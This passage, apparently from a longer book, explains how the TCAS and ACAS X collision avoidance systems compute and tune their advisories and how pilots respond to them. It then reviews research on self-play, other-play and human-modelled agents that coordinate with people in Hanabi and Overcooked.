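Large airliners have carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the 1990s. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) outlines how it works. TCAS extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an alert if they would soon pass too close. It calculates what would happen if the pilot, after a five-second delay, began a standard climb or descent, and picks the direction that leaves more room. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough vertical separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots comply.

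A pilot can remember those steps, but they are only an outline. Engineers added many more rules to handle noisy sensors, late responses and several intruders at once, and to decide when TCAS should strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. These rules interact, so the effects of changing one threshold can be hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes. Michael Castle, a systems engineer who worked on the successor for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that only "a small set of people" really understood the code (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). Collision avoidance logic was therefore already hard to understand when people wrote all of it, well before computers produced it.

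The rules also depended on assumptions about pilots. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instruction and descended instead. Telling the second crew to climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow that reversal.

### Computing the advisories

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed. Its engineers write down how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, rather than writing rules about when to alert. A computer then works out the best advisory for every situation and stores this policy as a table.

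In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, five variables describe a situation:

- the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder
- its own vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the advisory already on display
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation

The last variable reduces all the horizontal information to one number. This is possible because ACAS Xa, like TCAS, gives only vertical advice and so cannot change the aircraft's horizontal paths.

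The engineers' world model is a set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the chance that situation s will become situation s′ by the next time step if the system takes action a. In this model, the intruder changes its vertical speed at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The pilot responds after a random delay, with the same chance of starting to respond in each step until they do. Unlike most AI teammates, ACAS X therefore contains a model of its human partner, though that model is little more than one probability.

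The engineers also set numerical penalties, which anyone can read and dispute. The penalty is very large for a near midair collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Castle gave the example of a penalty of 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. If those were the only penalties, an advisory would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

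A computer then fills in the table by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the moment of the possible collision. At τ = 0 there is nothing left to decide, so the cost V(s) of a situation is high if the aircraft are too close and zero if they are not. One step earlier, each action a has the expected cost

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action and the sum runs over every situation that could follow. The situation as a whole costs as much as its cheapest action:

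V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

The computer then uses the costs for this step to calculate those for the step before, and repeats this until the table is full. Unlike reinforcement learning, this needs no trial and error, because the engineers supply the probabilities. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that the problem could need 10 million situations and that the table took up about 300 megabytes. The number of possible flight paths exceeds the number of particles in the universe, but an ordinary desktop computer did the calculation in about ten minutes.

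### An example in which waiting is best

All the numbers in this example are invented. A near collision costs 10,000, a new advisory 10 and a reversal 50. Two aircraft are at the same altitude and will pass each other in 30 seconds. The system can issue an advisory now or in 15 seconds' time. Dynamic programming starts with the later decision:

| Position 15 seconds before passing | Advisory so far | Cheapest action | Expected cost |
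|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below the intruder | None | Stay silent (0.05% risk) | 5 |
| Level with it | None | Climb or descend (1% risk) | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Above it | Climb | Keep climbing (no risk) | 0 |
| Level with it | Climb | Keep climbing (0.5% risk) | 50 |
| Below it | Climb | Reverse to a descent (1% risk) | 100 + 50 = 150 |

Now go back to the 30-second decision. If the system stays silent, small variations in flight will leave the aircraft above the intruder 45% of the time, below it 45% of the time and still level with it 10% of the time. The expected cost is

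0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 110 = 15.5.

If it issues a climb advisory, the aircraft ends up above the intruder 70% of the time and level with it 10% of the time. In the other 20% the intruder has climbed faster, and the aircraft is below it. The expected cost is

10 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 45.

The best action is to wait, although most people who saw an aircraft coming straight at them would want to do something. Waiting is also safer here, with a 0.145% chance of a near collision against 0.25% for an early climb, because climbing early may take the aircraft towards the intruder.

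The real logic also delays some advisories. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version of it, they found a notch in the region where the system alerts. The advisory came later if the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude than if one was slightly higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The reason is easy to follow once explained, but their experience had not led them to expect the delay.

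Small changes to the probabilities can reverse the decision. Suppose an early climb advisory puts the aircraft above the intruder 95% of the time, level with it 4% and below it 1%. Its expected cost falls to 10 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 150 = 13.5, and climbing at once becomes the better choice. To predict the advisory, a pilot would have to know which probabilities the engineers had used.

Uncertain sensor readings make prediction even harder. In flight, ACAS X averages the costs in the table over several possible positions, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that 15 seconds before passing, with no advisory so far, the aircraft is 80% likely to be above the intruder and 20% likely to be level with it. If silence carries a 20% risk of a near collision when the aircraft are level, its cost in that position is 2,000, and its average cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 404. The average cost of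 a climb is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. The system therefore advises a climb, even though silence is best in the most likely position. The pilot's display shows the intruder in one place, so the pilot sees none of the uncertainty that led to the advisory.

### Readable inputs and an unreadable table

Unlike a typical neural network, ACAS X keeps its world model separate from its cost function. People wrote both, and an engineer who dislikes an advisory can find out which one caused it. Representation mismatch is also small, because every pilot knows what altitude and vertical speed are. The table is still hard to understand, because each entry sums up everything that could happen afterwards, and nobody can do that calculation in their head for one situation, let alone millions.

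Engineers therefore look at the table in slices. A logic plot fixes three of the five variables and uses colours to show the best action for each combination of the other two. Holland and colleagues plotted two aircraft flying level and head-on. When the aircraft were 500 feet apart vertically, TCAS always issued an alert and ACAS X never did. A pilot could use that as a rule, but it holds only for this slice. In another slice, an aircraft that is already climbing and slightly below the intruder should keep climbing, because it has no time left to pass underneath. Katz and colleagues show a slice in which the system gives no advisory just before a collision, because no advisory could still prevent it and issuing one is penalised.

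Another approach is to write down a readable rule and have software check it. Katz and colleagues describe doing this for neural networks that researchers trained to imitate the table using less memory. A verification program can test, for instance, whether such a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. If the check succeeds, the rule has no exceptions under the stated assumptions, which no collection of plots can guarantee. But people have to think of the rule first, and the TCAS veterans probably would not have thought of the notch. Adaptive stress testing avoids this limitation by using reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. Engineers still have to work out the error boundary from the examples it finds.

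### Putting a price on surprising the pilot

Lincoln Laboratory first optimised ACAS X for safety and few alerts. The early versions did well on both, but pilots would have found them bewildering. Holland and colleagues found that the first version in their tuning programme reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. It also issued 54% more crossing advisories, which tell the pilot to pass through the intruder's altitude. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The calculation included a penalty for reversals, but it was too small to prevent this behaviour.

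The team produced nine versions in fifteen months. They ran each one on recorded and simulated encounters, listed the behaviours they disliked and changed the penalties. They raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one, so telling a level aircraft to climb carried a larger penalty than telling it to stay level. They also adjusted the penalties to discourage crossings, except where the aircraft were closing fast vertically and would cross before a pilot could respond.

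| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near collision | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts (climb or descend) | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

The paper gives two figures for alerts and two for reversals. Out of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system on board, 36 would still happen with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but Holland and colleagues give exact risk figures only for the last version, so it isn't clear whether making the behaviour more acceptable reduced safety.

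They considered a reversal acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made it unsafe. Otherwise, they held, the system should have chosen a better advisory to begin with. A pilot could often apply the same test, because the intruder's movement is a visible reason for the change. These penalties discourage the system from surprising the pilot, whereas the team-utility training in the previous section rewarded a model for being useful to a person. They make the table's advisories easier to anticipate, though the table itself is as hard to read as before.

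ACAS X strengthens advisories more often than TCAS because it starts with the gentlest one that seems safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and later weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. Pilots used to TCAS may therefore have to learn that a more urgent advisory can follow a mild first one.

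The comparison of alert rates has a weakness. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the recorded encounters as ones that had triggered TCAS, so the data excluded situations in which only ACAS X would alert. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, reports a fairer test in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). The agency used radar encounters that triggered either system, along with simulated traffic, and still found about 60% fewer advisories with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

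### The same display with different silences

ACAS Xa keeps the advisories and cockpit displays of TCAS. Rosenkrans reports that the designers wanted pilots to see and hear the same things and apply the same general training. This saves airlines much retraining and spares pilots from interpreting an unfamiliar message in an emergency.

The familiar display also encourages pilots to keep their old mental model, but some of what they learned from TCAS is no longer true. This is the compatibility problem from the CAJA experiments. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, TCAS issued advisories in 97% of very close encounters and ACAS Xa in 85%. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the agency found no harm to safety. But a pilot who has learned to assume that no advisory means no aircraft is very close will be wrong in 15% of very close encounters instead of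 3%. ACAS Xa also failed slightly more often to give a traffic warning at least five seconds before an advisory. The only remedy here is a warning in the training material, and EUROCONTROL recommended that it mention both points.

### Whether pilots follow the advisories

Pilots have never followed every advisory. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots intentionally departed from TCAS advisories 24.7% of the time. In the paper's own simulator study of aircraft landing side by side, pilots departed from the commanded manoeuvre in over 40% of cases, and collision avoidance suffered. In a second experiment, people judged the danger and chose manoeuvres by different criteria from those of the automatic systems. This may explain the departures, since a pilot who stopped to check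 an alert might well disagree with it. People reacted more consistently when they were shown the criteria behind the alerts.

The criteria in that experiment, such as a forbidden zone between the two approach paths, were simple enough to draw on a traffic display. The ACAS X table could not be drawn this way. A designer could show the penalty for each available action, but a pilot would learn little in five seconds from seeing 0.8 for giving no alert and 0.1 for levelling off.

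Two NASA studies tested pilots using ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters and similar aircraft that can also advise turns. In one, *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues had six helicopter pilots fly 60 encounters each in a moving simulator. In most conditions, the pilots did not fully comply with between 10% and 18% of advisories. The rate rose to 40% or 46% (the paper gives both) when they were hovering and the system used a mode that allowed descents close to the ground. In each of these cases, the pilot levelled off or climbed during a descend advisory because the ground was near.

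Many of the other refusals involved level-off advisories, which pilots disregarded to climb or descend away from the intruder. This complicates the reasoning behind the retuning of ACAS Xa, which replaced many climbs and descents with level-offs because level-offs disturb a flight less. An airliner pilot who was about to level off anyway will probably welcome the advisory, but a pilot who sees another aircraft at almost the same height may think it far too weak. The refusals show that the least disruptive advisory is not always the most acceptable one, although six helicopter pilots can't establish how airline crews, who use a different table, would respond.

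The same simulator study tested a mode in which coloured bands on the display marked the headings and vertical speeds to avoid, starting about 40 seconds before an advisory would normally come. With the bands, 32% of encounters in cruise and 60% of those in hover led to an advisory, compared with all of them in the other mode. The pilots had more time as well as more information, so the study cannot show how much the bands themselves contributed.

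Compliance can also hide distrust, so even a compliance rate of 100% is poor evidence of calibrated trust. In Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, two NASA test pilots took turns flying a helicopter against a real intruder. They followed every advisory but judged the guidance inappropriate in three encounters. In one, ACAS Xr turned them through 122 degrees. In the other two, it changed from a climb to a level-off and back to a climb within seconds, which made it seem unreliable to them. Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots may have chosen not to intervene because they could see the intruder and knew it was a test. In many encounters the aircraft also carried out the advisory automatically, so the pilots complied by not intervening.

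Designers can also prepare for pilots who do not comply. ACAS X consults its table again every second and uses a pilot model that includes late responses, so it relies less on pilots following any one advisory. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not, as happened before the Überlingen collision.

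### ACAS X in service

Pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months before its approval. Katz and colleagues report that this evaluation led to changes to the traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted ACAS Xa as a standard in November 2022. FlightGlobal reported that a European regulation in force since 10 March 2025 lets larger aircraft carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS.

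Bianco reports in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that by May 2026 ACAS Xa was in service and replacing TCAS as airlines refitted their fleets, but gives no fleet numbers. Bianco also writes that the onboard equipment compresses the table with neural networks. Katz and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, describe such networks only as research, and their account is more reliable. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an advisory, so regulators can compare alert rates in daily traffic with those in the simulations. This comparison also matters for pilots' mental models, because the simulations used a standard pilot response and real crews may behave differently as they get used to the new timing.

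In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that a bill drawn up afterwards would require the FAA to plan for widespread use of ACAS X, but had not become law a year later. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's collision avoidance programme, told investigators that a prototype of ACAS Xr would have warned the helicopter's crew of traffic 73 seconds before the impact. On the airliner, ACAS Xa would have done no more than TCAS, because both suppress manoeuvre advisories below a certain height. Suchy said the airliner's crew could have received one only if designers lowered that height. Lowering it would produce more advisories close to the ground, where the pilots in NASA's simulator most often refused to descend.

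## Game partners trained with copies of themselves: Hanabi and Overcooked

Unlike ACAS X, many agents that play cooperative games have no model of a person, because their designers train them by self-play. In self-play, an agent practises with or against copies of itself. This method needs no human players, and it produced superhuman programs for competitive games such as chess and Go, including AlphaZero. In a cooperative game, however, the agent has to work with a person who took no part in its training.

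Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show why wrongly assuming that the other player will play perfectly matters more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. If a human opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7, so the wrong assumption does no harm. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also makes the best move, but if a human partner moves differently, both get only 1 point.

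### How private conventions arise

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player picks a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The players lose one of their three lives if either plays a card that doesn't fit, and a perfect game scores 25.

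Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Copies of an agent can settle on any extra meaning that works for them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent that hinted at a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand. Another agent, trained separately by the same method, responded to the same hint by playing its second card. Only partners that trained together share these private conventions, and a person at the table could not guess either of them.

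Both agents came from a method called SAD, then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with other SAD agents, which differed only in the random starting point of their training and small details of their networks. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established the game as a test for AI, had already found that separately trained agents scored barely above zero together.

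Hanabi has little of the representation mismatch described earlier, because both partners use the same colours and numbers. However, a human partner does not know the agent's decision model, in particular what it will do after a given hint.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking to each other. They score only if they choose the same lever, and nine of the levers are worth 1.0 while the tenth is worth 0.9.

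An agent that practises with a copy soon settles on one of the nine, say lever 4, and earns 1.0 every time. A second agent, trained elsewhere, also settles on one of the nine. The chance that it is the same one is 1 in 9, so when the two agents meet they can expect

1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11.

If each had chosen the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9. Self-play would never lead them to it, because an agent playing with a copy of itself gets a lower reward from the odd lever than from the other nine.

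The nine levers are symmetric, which means that someone could swap their labels without changing the game. Nothing in the rules tells two strangers which of them to pick. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes the agent practise under that handicap. Let J(a, b) be the average score when policies a and b play together, and let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. The two methods then look for different policies:

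self-play: the π that maximises J(π, π)

other-play: the π that maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

If π is "pull lever 4" and φ swaps levers 4 and 7, the partner pulls lever 7 and both get nothing. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever is like it. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability q, and otherwise one of the nine, therefore scores on average

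0.9q² + (1 − q)² ÷ 9.

In the lever game used to illustrate other-play, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the odd one is worth 0.9. If each player chooses the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random from the other nine, their expected score is 0.11 at q = 0 and highest, at 0.9, when q = 1. Other-play therefore leads both strangers to the odd lever without any contact.

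The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way, but the numbers are not, because every stack starts at 1. Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. A rule such as "blue means play your second card" stops working if one agent's blue is the other's green, so the agents drop it during training. The researchers applied this relabelling to SAD and to a variant that also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

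| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with copies of themselves are almost identical, so a designer who measured only those scores would have seen little difference between the best and worst partners in the table.

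Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on telling symmetric things apart. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play keeps this convention because it stays the same however the colours are relabelled, yet it is just as hard for a person to understand. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage lever game in which agents trained by other-play can still learn incompatible policies unless they share a rule for breaking ties. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game they change from one kitchen to the next.

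Unlike the strangers in the lever game, people can coordinate using cues such as position. If the levers stood in a row, many people would probably try the first or the middle one. Other-play ignores such cues, so it was unclear whether it would work with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent was a strong baseline that scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent can evidently play well with unfamiliar machines and still play badly with people.

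### Overcooked with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. They don't need to give each other hints, because both can see everything.

The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play and a second kind in a small population of agents that learned together. For the third kind, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players' moves. The agent then practised with this network, in most kitchens after some initial self-play. To test all three kinds in simulation, the team used a second imitation network, trained on other recordings, as a stand-in for a person. The first two kinds did far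 worse with this stand-in than with copies of themselves, and the third did much better with it than they did.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the others in two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation and depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or deliberately got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

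The researchers describe what seemed to go wrong in the games, though they call these observations speculative. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It stood waiting for its partner to serve the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually worked only if everyone moved in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. It took the shortest route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions.

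A self-play policy in effect models its partner as a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues tested how well each policy predicted what people did in these games. The self-play policies predicted people poorly, but the imitation policy predicted them reasonably well, even though it was a simple network trained on a few recordings.

### A partner that people disliked without scoring worse

Game scores don't measure what it is like to work with such an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired 29 people with two agents, an other-play agent and SmartBot, whose programmer wrote its rules by hand. After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and then three with the other. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which agent was which.

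The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.71), and participants preferred SmartBot on every direct comparison except mental workload, on which they were split. Participants trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and thought it understood them better. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave the learned agent much lower marks than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

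The study had 29 participants and used a different deal in every game, so it could have missed a moderate difference in scores. That difference might not have favoured SmartBot. Three participants scored 24 in a game with the learned agent, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

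Participants could not predict how the agent would respond to their hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one complained. Another comment, made after the agent had failed to act on several hints, was "At this point, I don't know what the point is." The researchers also learned that a low workload rating often meant a participant had given up on the agent. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news account of the experiment, adds that people found the agent unreliable and untrustworthy even when the team was scoring well.

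A Hanabi team can score well even when the agent ignores some of the person's hints. The score counts the cards on the table at the end, and a strong agent can put many of them there through its own plays and by giving hints that the person can take literally. An ignored hint uses up a token and only sometimes leads to a lost life, but the person notices it every time. Experts are affected more because they normally recognise a situation and know what a good partner will do next, and that knowledge was of little use with the learned agent.

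In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people rely on shared conventions. Suppose the hints so far and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit a stack. Based on that information alone, playing the card carries a 62.5% risk of losing a life. Someone who plays it anyway usually has another reason, such as the way their partner hinted at it. The convention gap is the average risk calculated this way for the cards people played, minus the share of those cards that actually failed. It was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, where players publish their conventions and probably use them more than most players do. For pairs of rule-based agents, it was −0.6 points.

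They also analysed an older set of games between people and three rule-based agents. People played cards with a similar literal risk, between 38% and 41%, whichever agent they had. But their plays failed only 14.4% of the time with the better of the two agents that chose hints according to what the person should do next, compared with 34.4% with the agent that simply gave informative hints. Two enthusiasts supplied more than half of the plays, though the contrast with the informative-hint agent also held within individual participants. People seem to start with a mental model of a human partner and read intentions into a hint whether or not the agent was designed to convey any.

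Siu's team ran a larger version of the experiment, with 241 people and eight agents, for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). This time, some of the highest-rated agents were learned ones, trained by off-belief learning. At the first level of this method, the agent treats its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it takes hints only literally. At each higher level, it interprets moves as if an agent from the level below had made them. Because every meaning builds on the literal one, the agents have little room to develop private conventions. The dislike in the first experiment was therefore a reaction to one kind of learned partner rather than to learned partners in general.

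The team's score was again a poor guide to what people liked. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation. Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card that its information already showed would not fit. The paper also estimates that the rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of discarded cards that the agent's information showed were playable. That figure needs caution because a full percentage point lies outside the data, in which the seven non-random agents made this mistake at rates between 0 and 0.5%.

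### Varied partners

Collecting human games is slow and expensive, so many researchers have tried to prepare agents for people by training them with varied artificial partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a group of self-play agents for Overcooked and saved copies of each at several stages of training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them, including the early copies that still played badly. When paired with people, this agent scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained with an imitation of human play, and people strongly preferred it.

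The weakness of this approach is that all the training partners have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who likes making tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is just as good or better. An agent trained with varied partners ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, because none of those partners had favored tomatoes, and the mixed soup was worthless.

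Later methods therefore train agents with a wider range of partners, and several have worked with real people in small studies. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions and tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only their agent beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games and scored higher, with fewer collisions per delivery, when their partner had trained with a range of imperfect partners.

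Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent that had to cope with any layout might have to learn more general habits. Zhang and colleagues trained partners on thousands of computer-generated kitchens and then trained a new agent with those partners. This agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of what the partner will do. Seventy-three people played with it and with five other agents in two kitchens. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in both. It still scored the highest, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the rest.

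The agent's internal state also contained information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use that state to distinguish artificial partners from early and late stages of training, and when the same classifier was applied to human partners, its output loosely matched their reported Overcooked experience. This is a rudimentary team model of the kind that most AI systems lack, although it captures general skill and little about a particular person's intentions.

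Other gains have been shown only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues' agent also did best in 100 more generated kitchens, but all its partners there were other agents. *PopGen* (2026) tests whether an agent will do the work its partner leaves undone. With a scripted partner that plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, the new agent delivered about five onions to the pot per game and the self-play agent delivered none. A person who saw the empty pot would probably fetch the onions, so simulated partners can exaggerate a method's benefit, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' study.

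### Human-regularised agents and language models

A different approach is to let the agent improve on human play without straying far from it. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used records of human games to model Hanabi players at different skill levels. They trained an agent to be the best partner for that model, with a penalty for moves a person would be unlikely to make, and let it search ahead during play to handle unfamiliar situations. The agent did better than human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers. The method requires records of many human games, and most jobs have no comparable records.

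Language models can misinterpret each other's hints even though they have read a great deal of human writing, including, presumably, about human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game between two earlier models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. They played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life. GPT held a playable red 1 and a useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" again, reasoning that the newly marked card would now be obvious. GPT reasoned from a convention of experienced players, that nobody hints at a card unless it will be useful later. It concluded that both cards were playable, played the yellow 1 and lost the game.

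A person might reasonably have chosen either reading, but the two models chose different ones. Because both partners were machines, the example doesn't show how often people would have the same trouble. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents, including language models, by pairing them with programs built from records of human play. This is cheaper than testing with real people, which the paper still regards as the final test.

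### Would people learn the conventions with practice?

Most of these experiments are short. Hu and colleagues' players had one game with each agent, Siu's first group had three, and Zhang and colleagues' participants played for 200 time steps, half as long as Carroll's. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps so that partners would have time to adapt. Human Hanabi players also need time to get used to each other, and they agree on conventions before the game and discuss it afterwards. A fair objection is therefore that the experiments measure people's worst performance, and that a regular partner would learn what the agent's hints mean.

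In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues saw people work out within a single game which route an agent kept taking, and move out of its way. They suspect that this is why self-play agents did better with people than with a simulated human partner, which could not learn. In the first Hanabi experiment, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second. But participants switched agents between sets, so they must have been learning the game or the interface at least as much as either partner.

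The less regular a private convention is, the longer it would take to learn. If a blue hint always meant "discard your first card", an attentive player could notice after a few games. But the Hanabi agents use networks with a memory of earlier moves, so their response to a hint can depend on all the moves before it. Even the much simpler error patterns in CAJA could take workers dozens of rounds to learn. Siu and colleagues judged that people could not read such conventions "without extensive observation".

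Even a player who learned an agent's conventions might not benefit for long. Separately trained SAD agents scored 2.52 with each other because each training run produced different conventions. Retraining an agent from scratch could therefore make everything its human partner had learned about it useless, even if its score with a copy stayed the same. That would be a more drastic version of the incompatible updates in CAJA, which kept at least some of the old error boundary.

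Telling people an agent's conventions may work better than letting them find the conventions themselves. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), researchers trained Hanabi agents to follow a strategy stated in plain language. People coordinated with these agents much more effectively when they knew the instruction. This works because the instruction was written before training and shaped what the agents learned. With a self-play agent, someone would have to discover the conventions before anyone could teach them.

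A first meeting can't show what a long partnership would be like. None of these studies had people practise with one self-play agent for weeks, so they don't show how far practice would close the gap. The nearest evidence comes from Hu, Wu and colleagues, who had experts play repeatedly with two agents. The human-regularised agent still did better, although the other agent had also trained with a model of human play and so had fewer strange habits for them to learn.

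## Explaining a game-playing partner: StarCraft II and Minecraft

Most of the methods researchers tested in Hanabi and Overcooked change how an agent plays. A designer can instead leave the agent as it is and explain it to the person who works with it. DARPA's XAI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid eleven teams to develop such explanations. Its goal was to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

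Gunning and Aha list three strategies for making AI explainable in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Some built models with a readable structure from the start. Others treated a finished network as a black box (a system whose workings the user cannot see or follow) and experimented on it to infer a simpler model of its behaviour. The teams then had to test their explanations on people. DARPA's measures covered users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system, their task performance, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

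### An agent with no rule to explain

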